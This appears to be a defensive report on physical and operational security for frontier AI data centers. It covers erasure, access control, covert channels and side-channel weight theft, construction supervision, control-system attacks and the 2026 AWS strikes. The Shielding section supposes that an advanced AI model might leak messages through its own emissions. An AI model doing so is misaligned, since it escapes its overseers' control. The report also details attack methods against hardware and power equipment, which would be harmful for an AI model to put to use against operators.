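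A supplier usually wants a failed part back before it honors the warranty. The operator should remove the drives first, and server makers sell contracts that let customers keep them. A dead board can't erase its own flash memory, so for the most sensitive systems it may be simplest to destroy the board and pay for a new one. An attacker at the repair center could also examine the operator's settings or alter a part that is going back to the same customer, so a repaired part should go through the same checks as a new one.

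Technicians also have an opportunity to tamper with hardware. Drudge Retort's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a reposted opinion piece, argues that short-term local contractors who routinely swap servers in shared data centers could replace components with altered ones. It cites no case of this happening. The risk is still real, because technicians have a legitimate reason to bring spare parts and open servers. Operators can supply the spare parts and diagnostic laptop themselves, have an employee watch the work, and require new attestation before the server rejoins the cluster. At dozens of repairs per day, these precautions require several permanent staff.

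### Erasure and disposal

NIST's current guide to erasing data, SP 800-88 Revision 2 (September 2025), distinguishes three methods. Clearing overwrites a device's data through ordinary commands, which defeats simple recovery tools. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory. Destroying makes recovery infeasible and also leaves the device unusable. The guide refers operators to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for detailed techniques.

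Overwriting is an unreliable way to erase solid-state drives, because they set aside spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach. The drive's own erase command should cover that memory, but whether it does depends on the drive's firmware. In 2011, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested such commands and found one drive that reported success while all its data was still there.

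Destroying every copy of the encryption key is faster and can count as purging, but only if the drive never held unencrypted data. If a key service outside the drive holds the key, the operator can destroy the key even when the drive no longer starts. If a self-encrypting drive keeps the key inside, a dead drive can't carry out the command to erase it and has to be shredded. A shredder built for hard disks may leave flash chips intact, so the NSA requires particles of at most 2 millimeters for solid-state drives.

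Careless disposal can expose data even without a determined attacker. When Morgan Stanley's wealth management business closed two data centers in 2016, it hired a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the movers sold thousands of devices to another company, and that some were resold on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. A buyer in Oklahoma alerted the bank in 2017. The bank recovered some of the devices but not the vast majority. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $35 million penalty over failures that affected about 15 million customers.

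In a separate replacement of office equipment, the bank lost track of 42 servers. They had built-in encryption, but the bank had left it off for years. An AI operator can avoid both failures by encrypting every drive before storing data on it and tracking each drive until it is destroyed. Staff scan the drive's serial number when it leaves the rack and again at the shredder, then compare the two lists at the end of the day. If a drive is missing, they can start looking for it before the camera footage is deleted.

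## Access control and eavesdropping in secure buildings

An operator who tracks every drive still has to control who can reach the racks. Walls, doors and guards provide most of this control, but they protect less well against an eavesdropper, who may be able to pick up signals from the equipment without touching it.

### From the fence to the rack

A visitor to a large data center passes a series of barriers. A fence delays a climber by only a few seconds, so operators usually add sensors or cameras that raise an alarm. Bollards and crash-rated gates stop vehicles. To earn M50, a common US rating, a barrier must stop a 15,000-pound truck traveling at 50 miles per hour. Guards at the gate and in the lobby check visitors against a list of expected names.

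The lobby often leads to an entry vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two doors that can't be open at the same time. It admits one person per check, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. In the data halls, steel-mesh cages separate the equipment of customers who share a building, and the racks have their own locks.

Many doors combine a badge with a biometric check. The badge makes a false match less likely because the reader compares the finger with only one employee's print. Suppose a fingerprint reader wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000. A thief with a stolen badge then has a 0.01 percent chance of getting in. If there is no badge and the reader compares the finger with the prints of 1,000 employees, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

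### Detection, delay and response

A barrier buys time, but the time is useful only once someone knows that an intruder is there. Engineers who protect nuclear sites call this timely detection:

detection time + response time < time the intruder still needs

Suppose an intruder needs eight minutes to get from the fence to a storage drive. An operator takes one minute to confirm an alarm on camera, and guards take another five to arrive.

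| Where the first alarm sounds | Time the intruder still needs | Guards, after six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 8 minutes | 2 minutes early |
| Building door | 7 minutes | 1 minute early |
| Vestibule | 5 minutes | 1 minute late |
| Data hall and cage | 3 minutes | 3 minutes late |
| Rack | 1 minute | 5 minutes late |

A rack lock that took four more minutes to break would make the vestibule and data hall alarms useful too. A taller fence without a sensor would add nothing, because it would delay intruders only before an alarm had alerted the guards. Guards who arrive late may still catch a thief leaving, but they can't undo sabotage.

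Insiders are harder to stop with alarms and guards than outside intruders are. A technician with a valid badge sets off no alarm and may need only a minute to pull a drive. Only someone already there could intervene in time, which is the main argument for two-person rules, under which nobody works on the equipment alone. The second person has to understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong.

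### How installed systems fail

The timeline assumes that the equipment works. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a white paper for the Security Industry Association, a US trade group, describes sites where it doesn't. Some designers specify license plate readers at angles that make reading a plate impossible. Others mount cameras for facial recognition 18 feet high. Such a camera is about 12.5 feet above an adult's face, so it looks down at 40 degrees on someone 15 feet away. The angle falls to 15 degrees only when the person is 47 feet away, where the face fills much less of the picture.

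Some perimeter systems aren't working when the data center opens, so the owner has to rely on temporary measures. In the example above, losing the fence alarm would cut the guards' margin from two minutes to one. Other owners discover after the warranty expires that key components are missing or wrongly installed.

Dunton blames specifications copied from other industries, late budget cuts and divided responsibility. Builders usually handle fences and gates while security contractors handle cameras and locks, and often nobody is responsible for connecting the two. A gate can pass its crash test even if the control room has no way to supervise it. Physical security gets 5 percent or less of many construction budgets, and sometimes less than 1 percent at major companies. A small share alone doesn't prove neglect, since 1 percent of a $2 billion building is $20 million. The paper doesn't count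 how many sites had each fault, and the trade group's members sell the equipment. Still, the advice to pay contractors for demonstrated performance, not just installation, is sound.

Operators also want to replace some guards with sensors and remote monitoring. Users told Dunton that AI analytics had cut nuisance alarms by as much as 90 percent. If a site has 200 nuisance alarms per night and each takes a minute to check, a 90 percent cut would free three hours of a remote operator's time. But a remote operator can't stop an intruder, so if the nearest police are 15 minutes away, even the fence alarm in the example comes too late.

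### Tests and official audits

Companies rarely publish the results of physical penetration tests, in which they hire people to try to get in, so the best public numbers come from government sites. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) carried bomb components past the guards at all ten high-security federal buildings they tested. In 2024, the GAO reported that guards had missed prohibited items such as a baton or pepper spray in about half of 27 covert tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled banned items through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

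Data center guards see fewer people and can search each one more thoroughly, so they may do better. But an operator that has never tested its guards has little reason to assume they will.

Physical security can also fail because guards do not respond properly to a break-in. In July 2012, three peace activists, one aged 82, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that an important camera had been out of service for about six months and that officers were used to frequent false alarms. Guards who heard the activists hammering on the wall assumed the noise was maintenance work. Y-12 had more layers of security than almost any data center, but its guards did not treat the warnings as real until the activists had reached their target.

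### ICD 705 and the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues adapted their building rules from ICD 705, the US government's rules for secure rooms. Under the adapted rules, a Red Zone is any area where staff or equipment can reach protected information over the network. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, though it may be in the same building.

| Feature | Ordinary commercial site | Red Zone in the SL5 draft |
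|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Walled halls, often with mesh cages | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing |
| Entry | Badge, often with a biometric check | Vestibule, several forms of identification and tailgating sensors at every entrance |
| Alarm response | Up to the operator | 5 minutes, or 15 if the material is in approved locked containers |
| Working alone | Commonly allowed | Prohibited |
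| Wireless devices | Commonly allowed | Prohibited |
| Emanations | Rarely addressed | Shielded rooms and conditioned power |
| Approval | Outside auditors, if customers ask for them | The company's own security chief or site manager |

Nobody can lock a running cluster in a safe overnight, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply. In the earlier example, even a five-minute response was fast enough for only the two outermost alarms, so a Red Zone needs guards nearby and sensors well outside its walls. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for outer layers such as fences and controlled areas. They also call for hardened, alarmed conduit around cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone. An AI hall will be harder to seal than an office because every cooling pipe and power cable needs an opening in the shielded wall.

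Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must always be present. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 staff hours per week, or more than eight full-time employees, not counting vacation. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommend only as much friction as the risk requires. By that standard, the two-person rule is easy to justify for a room that holds master keys, but not for a hall of ordinary servers.

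Read literally, the rule that anyone in a Red Zone needs SenL-5 clearance or an escort also applies to researchers at their desks, because Red Zones include every place with access to the SL5 Network, even city offices. SenL-5 is the highest clearance and is meant for a small group of people with custody of the model weights. Either a large research staff would need that clearance, or most of them would need an escort at work. A separate rule for offices would solve this.

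### Vetting the staff

Employees at every level fill out a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. The requirements increase with access. SenL-3 employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, the company interviews the employee and their references, and the employee must give notice of travel. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the employee leaves the company. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

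A private company can search only the records it can legally access, so it may miss a foreign intelligence connection that a government would know about. State law may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. *Open Questions*, a web page of the SL5 draft, names California and Illinois as difficult cases. Government help with vetting has become more likely since the draft came out. A June 2026 US presidential memorandum lists it among the ways agencies could work with AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

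The draft's weakest point is probably its approval process. An executive under pressure to open a facility would also certify that it meets the standard, and *Open Questions* asks whether such self-certification provides real assurance. The GAO's results suggest a partial remedy, which is to have outsiders try to get in unannounced before the first weights arrive and regularly afterwards.

### Signals that malware can send

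Intelligence agencies have long shielded rooms against emanations, the unintended signals that equipment gives off. An eavesdropper can record these signals while the equipment runs normally, or plant malware that uses them as a covert channel.

*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) reviews covert channels that use radio waves, magnetic fields, light, sound, heat, vibration and power lines. These channels are slow. The rates below come from earlier experiments listed in *xLED* (2017), and the times show how long it would take to send 10 kilobytes of text, or a few pages, at each rate.

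| Source of the signal | Bits per second | 256-bit key | Short text | 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB data lines | 4,800 | 0.05 seconds | 17 seconds | 106 years |
| Memory bus | Up to 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 80 seconds | 507 years |
| Graphics card and video cable | 480 | 0.5 seconds | 3 minutes | 1,060 years |
| Keyboard lights | 150 | 1.7 seconds | 9 minutes | 3,400 years |
| Hard disk noise | 3 | 85 seconds | 7 hours | 169,000 years |
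| Fan noise | 0.25 | 17 minutes | 4 days | 2 million years |

Researchers keep finding new ways to make computer hardware transmit data. *RAMBO* (2024) describes malware that makes a computer's memory emit radio signals, and *SPECTER* (2026) does something similar by switching the power to USB devices. In one recent experiment, a GPU sent 133 bits per second through its magnetic field over up to 35 centimeters, and by radio over 14 meters. Sending the 2 TB model at that rate would take 3,800 years.

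A thief could try to speed this up with many transmitters. One hundred machines sending at the USB rate would need about a year for the original model and 24 days for the 125 GB version. They would have to transmit without interfering with each other, among thousands of other noisy machines, to receivers that nobody notices. The experiments in the table didn't test this.

Most of these channels work only over short distances, so ordinary access control helps against them. The full title of *COVID-bit* (2022) includes a warning to keep at least 2 meters away from an isolated computer. In many of the attacks Guri describes, the receiver is a nearby smartphone, which the SL5 ban on wireless devices would keep out of the room. Light is the main exception, because a camera that can see a status light can read it from tens or even hundreds of meters away, but a windowless room blocks the view from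 outside.

### What the hardware gives away by itself

An eavesdropper without malware has to infer what a chip is calculating from the signals it emits. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Kraken* using correlation power analysis. When a chip overwrites a stored number, the energy it uses depends on how many bits flip. For example, changing 0011 to 0101 flips two bits. The attacker feeds the model known inputs, calculates how many bits each input would flip for every possible value of one weight, and picks the value whose predictions best match the recorded signal.

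Researchers recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny image-recognition network by placing a probe right above the exposed chip of a small NVIDIA computer. They had to choose the inputs to isolate one weight at a time. Their paper gives two averages for the number of recordings needed, 100,000 and 300,000.

Horvath and colleagues then tried to recover weights from a language model with about one billion parameters running on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, using an antenna 100 centimeters away behind glass. They targeted three weights and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights next to each one. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They conclude that weights leak at this distance, but that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

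Without the seven known neighbors, an attacker would need an estimated maximum of 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight. For a trillion weights, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ guesses, or more than 500,000 years on a machine testing a trillion per second. The more realistic target is a small set of weights that a company has added to a public model through fine-tuning, because the attacker can download the rest.

A model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, is much easier to recover. Researchers at NC State University obtained it by placing a probe on top of one of Google's AI chips, though they needed access to the chip and a second device of the same kind. In a newer attack, a team identified model structures from up to 6 meters away or through walls, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*. The attack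 worked on five types of GPU and identified layers with up to 97.6 percent accuracy. A frontier model spread over thousands of accelerators would be a harder target than one GPU, but a description of its architecture could fit on a page.

### Shielding

For racks that process protected weights, Thiergart and colleagues require metal enclosures that weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. For a radio signal in open air, that is about the same loss as moving an eavesdropper's antenna from 1 meter away to 100 kilometers away. They also suggest that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through its own emissions, in which case an attacker wouldn't need to plant malware.

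A shielded rack lets signals out when its door is open, and each cable needs a filter. Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through the metal enclosures that block radio waves, as Guri notes, though they fade within a short distance. *Open Questions* does not settle whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or whether less would be enough.

On current evidence, emanations could expose keys, passwords, short texts such as users' questions, and a model's architecture, but not the complete weights of a frontier model, which would take years to send even over the fastest channel in the table. An operator with a limited budget should therefore start by shielding the few machines that hold master keys. If accelerators decrypt weights themselves, as the SL5 draft proposes, the operator should shield them next, because each one then holds a key that could decrypt a stolen copy of the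 weights.

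## Construction and operation of gigawatt campuses

Access controls and shielding protect a finished building, but the largest AI campuses run accelerators in some buildings for years while crews build the next.

### The scale of a campus

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, opened its first building in September 2025. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Hyperion, which Meta is building in rural Louisiana, is larger and hasn't started operating. The power figures below come from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Meta Hyperion* by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The workforce figures come from *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* in the construction magazine ENR, Goldman's *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (2026) and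 WWNO's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026).

| | Stargate Abilene | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 3.5 square kilometers | 11 square kilometers, about 13 planned |
| IT power | 824 megawatts | 1,632 megawatts projected for 2028; Meta plans 5,000 |
| Main contractors | DPR, Rosendin Electric, Southland Brandt | Turner, Mortenson, DPR |
| Construction workers | 2,785 in July 2025, nearly 5,000 expected at peak | More than 3,700 in early 2026, about 7,500 expected at peak |

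IT power covers only the computing hardware. Crusoe (2025) puts Abilene's total capacity, including cooling, at 1.2 gigawatts. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that Crusoe later claimed a larger workforce of 7,000 people per day.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts. Epoch AI inferred the opening of the last two from how long earlier buildings had taken. It found no concrete evidence that the Hyperion site alone would reach Meta's figure of 5 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Two Epoch AI pages give different figures for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, at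 946 and 1,246 megawatts.

When Abilene's first building began running, crews were still finishing the second one beside it. Microsoft's neighboring site should open its first building in September 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, so by then AI hardware will have been running near construction work for about two years. At Colossus 2, the third building had half a roof in June 2026 while the rest of the site ran at an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

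Meta has saved time in New Albany, Ohio, by putting accelerators in long tents, which Fast Company describes as puncture-proof, waterproof fabric over an aluminum frame. Fabric alone wouldn't meet the SL5 draft's requirement for continuous walls with soundproofing, though Meta could build stronger rooms inside. Anyone with an infrared camera on a drone could also tell which tents were running. In August 2026 infrared video used in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the roof vents glow on four tents but not on two neighboring ones.

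### What construction crews can reach

Crews can legitimately carry tools almost anywhere on the site, often before the locks and cameras work. A crew member could run an extra cable to the management network, install an altered cooling controller or leave a radio above a ceiling. These examples are inferences from the work crews do, not reported incidents.

The last months of construction are the most sensitive, because crews are then fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the networks. Epoch AI assumes that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation. At Abilene, DPR managed 60 subcontractors and the other main contractors had about 30 more. Crews "hopscotch" between halls, with one crew moving from the first to the third while another moves from the second to the fourth, so one worker may have access to many halls. *Meta commits $50B to Louisiana data center,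 surrounding region* (Thibault, 2026) reports that DPR is also one of Hyperion's contractors. An attacker who recruits someone at a large contractor may therefore reach the sites of rival developers.

Dunton found that owners may know little about what subcontractors order, even when the specification runs to more than 70 pages and names exact models. Substitutions then go unnoticed until something fails.

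### The US embassy in Moscow

In 1979 the United States began building a new embassy in Moscow with Soviet workers and materials. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), the Soviets made the precast concrete parts off site, without American supervision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes listening devices in the concrete and where steel beams met, and reinforcing bars altered to work as transmitters. The workers had also added loose diodes, wrenches and pipes to confuse anyone searching with a detector.

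US officials had warnings as early as 1979. Robert Lamb, an assistant secretary of state, told Congress in 1987 that supervisors had known about the bugging and that construction workers had told them about devices coming in. A newspaper report in the archive Papers Past describes his testimony. The Americans had expected to find and neutralize the devices later, but the Soviets had used the structure itself as a listening device. The project's acting director did not stop work until August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete.

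The Soviet Union was building its own embassy in Washington at the time, with American workers and much stricter rules. About 30 Soviets watched 100 workers. In Moscow, 20 to 30 US Navy construction personnel watched 600 to 800 workers, at best one for every 20 workers. The Soviets marked rooms on their plans only as "office area", while the American plans identified nearly every office by name. After finding bugs in the walls of their Washington residences, the Soviets X-rayed "each inch of steel the night before it was put up", an architect told the Los Angeles Times (1987).

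The Senate committee recommended demolishing the Moscow building, and President Reagan agreed. In December 1991, while the building was still standing, the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador the plans of the bugging and a case of devices. The ambassador replied that people would assume the KGB had left a quarter of the bugs undisclosed.

Congress eventually approved $240 million for a partial rebuild. Contractors removed everything above the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse for sensitive work, leaving the lower floors for public business. The contractors needed top secret clearances, and armed US guards escorted the materials from Finland. The embassy opened in May 2000, at a total cost of more than $370 million.

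The US government's technical specifications for ICD 705 now require a construction security plan before construction starts and a site security manager to enforce it. Inspectors need to see the work before the walls are closed, while they can photograph it in minutes. Searching a wall later may require breaking it open.

### Applying this to thousands of workers

At the Soviet ratio of watchers to workers, Hyperion would need about 2,250 watchers at its peak, more than twice its planned permanent staff of 1,000. A private developer without a classified contract also generally can't obtain clearances for its workers. The builders in Moscow had years to finish the rebuild, while DPR and its partners took about ten months for each data hall at Abilene.

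Most of a campus doesn't need this treatment. The embassy bugs were meant to pick up conversations, and a data hall is noisy and has few of them. A transmitter in the concrete would also be far too slow to send a frontier model's weights. An attacker would gain more from the rooms that hold encryption keys, network equipment or control systems. Ordinary crews could therefore build the shell, and vetted crews could fit out those rooms.

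Suppose 300 of Hyperion's 7,500 workers do the sensitive work. At the Soviet ratio, they would need 90 watchers, who would cost $13.5 million per year at $150,000 each. This is far less than the $3.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for one Abilene building with its chips. Delay may cost more than the watchers, because if the building and chips last five years, each idle day wastes about $2 million. A week of inspection that kept the building closed would therefore cost $15 million. Inspecting one room while crews work in another would avoid most of this cost.

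The fast schedule depends on repetition, which also helps inspectors. DPR's project lead told ENR that someone who takes 20 steps into a hall has seen all of it. An inspector can therefore compare photographs of each hall with a trusted reference and look for an extra box or cable. This works less well for parts that arrive sealed. Each of Abilene's first two buildings has 672 prefabricated wall panels, and an operator worried about hidden devices like those built into the US embassy in Moscow would have to supervise the factory or scan the panels on delivery.

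Rosendin has assigned 180 supervisors to a crew of about 1,200, or about one for every seven workers. The supervisors check workmanship and work for the contractor, so they can't replace independent watchers, but they could still report an unexpected device or a worker in the wrong hall.

For partly live sites, Dunton recommends marked boundaries between the live areas and those under construction, separate access to each, and temporary cameras. Owners should also see subcontractors' orders, including serial numbers and firmware versions. These measures are feasible at Abilene's pace of construction, but a developer that wants a Weight Enclave in a new building should choose the rooms for it before the walls are built.

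Developers could also keep their floor plans vague, as the Soviets did, at almost no cost. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Project Plaid* (2025) gives the floor area, materials and schedule of Abilene's third building, and the air permit application for the first two includes blueprints. Regulators need some of this information, but they rarely need the location of the room that holds the keys.

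### Power plants and cooling

Once a campus is running, its operator has to manage equipment that used to belong mostly to utilities. Abilene has a 200-megawatt substation, a second one built for 1 gigawatt, and its own gas plant. Colossus 2 gets power from turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and Cleanview, an energy data company, says the power arrives over medium-voltage lines. At Hyperion, the utility Entergy has asked to build ten gas plants.

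The operational technology (OT) on a gigawatt campus consists largely of industrial controllers, small computers that open breakers, start turbines, and set pumps and valves, usually on instructions from a central control system. An attacker who controls these computers can stop the servers without breaking into any server.

Problems with power and cooling equipment took the Abilene campus offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which cites The Information. Nobody in that account suggests an attack. But engineers expect such problems at a new campus, so they could easily mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

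A rough calculation shows how little time an operator has when cooling fails:

t = m × c × ΔT / P

Here t is the time in seconds, m the mass of water in the cooling loop, c the heat needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree (4,186 joules), ΔT the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and P the heat from the servers in watts. An Abilene hall can run 25 megawatts of computing equipment. If its loop held 100 metric tons of water and could warm by 20°C, the operator would have about five and a half minutes after the chillers stopped before the water reached that limit. If the pumps stopped too, the chips would overheat much sooner. Accelerators slow down and then switch off to prevent heat damage, so the likely result is an interrupted training run rather than permanent damage to the chips.

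### Cyberattacks on control systems

In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Months earlier, they had entered the office networks through infected email attachments and stolen the logins that staff used to reach the control systems remotely. They used this access to open breakers while operators watched their cursors move. They also disabled equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. A data center whose substation can be controlled remotely could be vulnerable to the same method.

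Permanent damage is harder to cause but possible. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by remotely opening its breaker and closing it out of step several times. The turbine-driven generators at an AI campus also need protection against out-of-step closing, though a particular site's vulnerability depends on its relays. Replacing a machine could take far longer than restoring power, since Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for some large turbines.

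More recently, in October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, forcing the affected stores to discard stock, according to WilmerHale. A single attack could also affect many data halls at Abilene. All 32 halls follow the same design and probably use the same controllers, so a flaw in one may exist in all of them.

Two data center cases, one a laboratory finding and the other an accident, together make a deliberate shutdown quite plausible. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trellix found flaws in power management products from CyberPower and Dataprobe that could let an attacker cut power to servers. Later that year, a contractor upgrading an Equinix data center in Singapore sent a wrong signal that closed the valves from the chilled-water tanks. The hall overheated, and customers of two banks couldn't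 complete about 2.5 million transactions.

In February 2024, US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was preparing for possible cyberattacks on American infrastructure and had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. They said the group could use such access to manipulate the air conditioning in server rooms, among other things, but didn't report that it had done so.

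A sudden shutdown can also affect the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at nearly the same time, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Grid operators handled the drop, but an attacker who controlled the switches at a gigawatt campus could cause a similar one deliberately and repeatedly.

### Defending the controls

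WilmerHale recommends separate networks for power, cooling, building controls, physical security, offices and tenants, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. Remote access should be off by default, and vendors who need it should get approval for a limited time. Limiting access this way would have made the Ukrainian attack harder, but it is inconvenient at a new campus, where vendors constantly adjust equipment and the operator may be in a hurry to restart a hall.

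The cluster needs some connection to the building's controls, as in NVIDIA's design. The operator can send temperature and flow readings to the cluster through a data diode and keep commands on the building's side. If the cluster has to request more cooling, a simple device between the cluster and the controls can accept only requests within safe limits.

Some protection should work without any network. A relay can block a generator's breaker from closing out of sync, and a thermal switch can shut down a pump that overheats. These devices help only if nobody can change their settings remotely. In 2017, attackers installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where someone had left a physical key in the position that allowed reprogramming.

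WilmerHale also advises operators to find out where their backups share a vendor, firmware or control path, and to test whether the site can run without vendors or outside connections. Two chillers with the same flawed controller may fail together. Different controllers reduce that risk but give staff more systems to learn and patch, so variety is probably best used in the backup equipment.

When a campus opens one building at a time, the operator can test each new building before it receives any model weights. The operator can run the building at full load, disconnect the outside links, switch off the central controls and see whether the staff can keep the cooling going by hand.

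## Attacks on data centers and the choice of site

Backup equipment helps when a machine breaks, but an explosion can destroy the machine, its backup and the wiring between them. Few people tried to bomb a data center before 2026. In April 2021, the FBI arrested Seth Pendley of Texas after he collected inert devices that he thought were explosives from an undercover agent. He wanted to blow up Amazon data centers in Virginia and believed this would take down about 70 percent of the internet. Three months earlier, a member of the public had reported his posts on a militia forum. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

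On Christmas Day 2020, a man blew up his vehicle beside an AT&T building in Nashville. The building remained standing and much of the equipment inside survived, but fire and water disabled the backup power. Phone and internet service then failed in parts of several states, including at emergency call centers.

In wartime, data centers have been attacked with heavier weapons. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in its invasion. Ukraine's parliament had changed the law shortly before the war to let the government keep its data in foreign clouds, and officials moved much of that data abroad in the following weeks.

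### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has 39 regions, according to Fortune (2026). Each region has at least three availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers and is meant to fail independently of the region's other zones.

On the afternoon of March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. According to an AWS status message quoted by 404 Media, firefighters cut power to the building and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on.

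AWS's main storage service, S3, initially kept working normally because AWS designed it to survive the loss of one zone. The next morning, AWS confirmed a power failure in a second zone, and customers began to see high failure rates when storing or retrieving data. According to AWS's own updates, copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), nearly 19 hours passed between the first zone's shutdown and the confirmation of the second failure, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the two losses simultaneous. The gap gave customers who reacted to the first strike time to copy their data out of S3.

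Machines already running in the third zone mostly kept running, but nobody could start new ones there. The console that customers use to manage their systems also failed, which made it harder to move them elsewhere.

On March 2, a zone in Bahrain also lost power. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a Bahrain site, according to the updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some cases water from fire suppression caused further damage. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain* counts more than 109 affected services in the UAE region and names three large banks, a ride-hailing company and two payments firms among the customers disrupted.

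Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, as Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* describes. AWS dates the loss of a second Bahrain zone to April, and that loss took the whole region offline. Its forecasts grew steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Restoring the first UAE zone will take several hours |
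| March 2 | Recovery will take at least a day |
| March 3 | Recovery will be "prolonged" |
| April 30 | Restoring both regions will take several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in the first UAE zone, can't be restored |

The April estimate comes from *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (Arab News, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) treats the September notices as an admission of permanent data loss, which is a fair reading because AWS said it had exhausted every option. Most Bahrain customers had moved before the region failed, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had stayed operational through March.

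These updates are the best evidence on what failed, but AWS hasn't disclosed how many servers it lost or why it couldn't read the surviving disks. Claims from the attackers are less reliable. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced a cruise-missile strike in July on what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. In its September account, AWS attributes the region's failure to the April disruption and doesn't confirm a July strike.

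The United States and Israel attacked data centers in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*.

### Why the backups failed

A simplified storage system shows why losing the second zone mattered so much. Suppose the system cuts each file into six pieces and computes three more from them, so that any six of the nine can rebuild the file. Each of three zones stores three pieces. If one zone fails, six pieces remain and users notice nothing, but if two fail, only three remain and the file is unreadable, even though every disk in the last zone works.

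This three-zone layout is very safe when failures are independent. If each zone is down 0.1 percent of the time, at least two will be down together for about 95 seconds per year. An attacker who targets all three zones makes their failures depend on each other. If the attacker has a 50 percent chance of disabling each zone, the chance of losing at least two is also 50 percent.

Computing capacity has a similar limit. To carry a load L on n equal zones after losing k of them, an operator needs a total capacity of

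C = L × n / (n − k)

An operator with three zones needs total capacity of 1.5 times its normal load to survive the loss of one zone, and three times its normal load to survive the loss of two. Few operators would pay for two idle data centers for each one in use.

Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a facility whose servers are intact. In the first UAE zone, the power was shut off so that firefighters could work safely, and even undamaged generators could not be used. Water takes longer to deal with, because equipment that survives a fire may have to be dried, inspected and partly replaced before it is safe to switch on.

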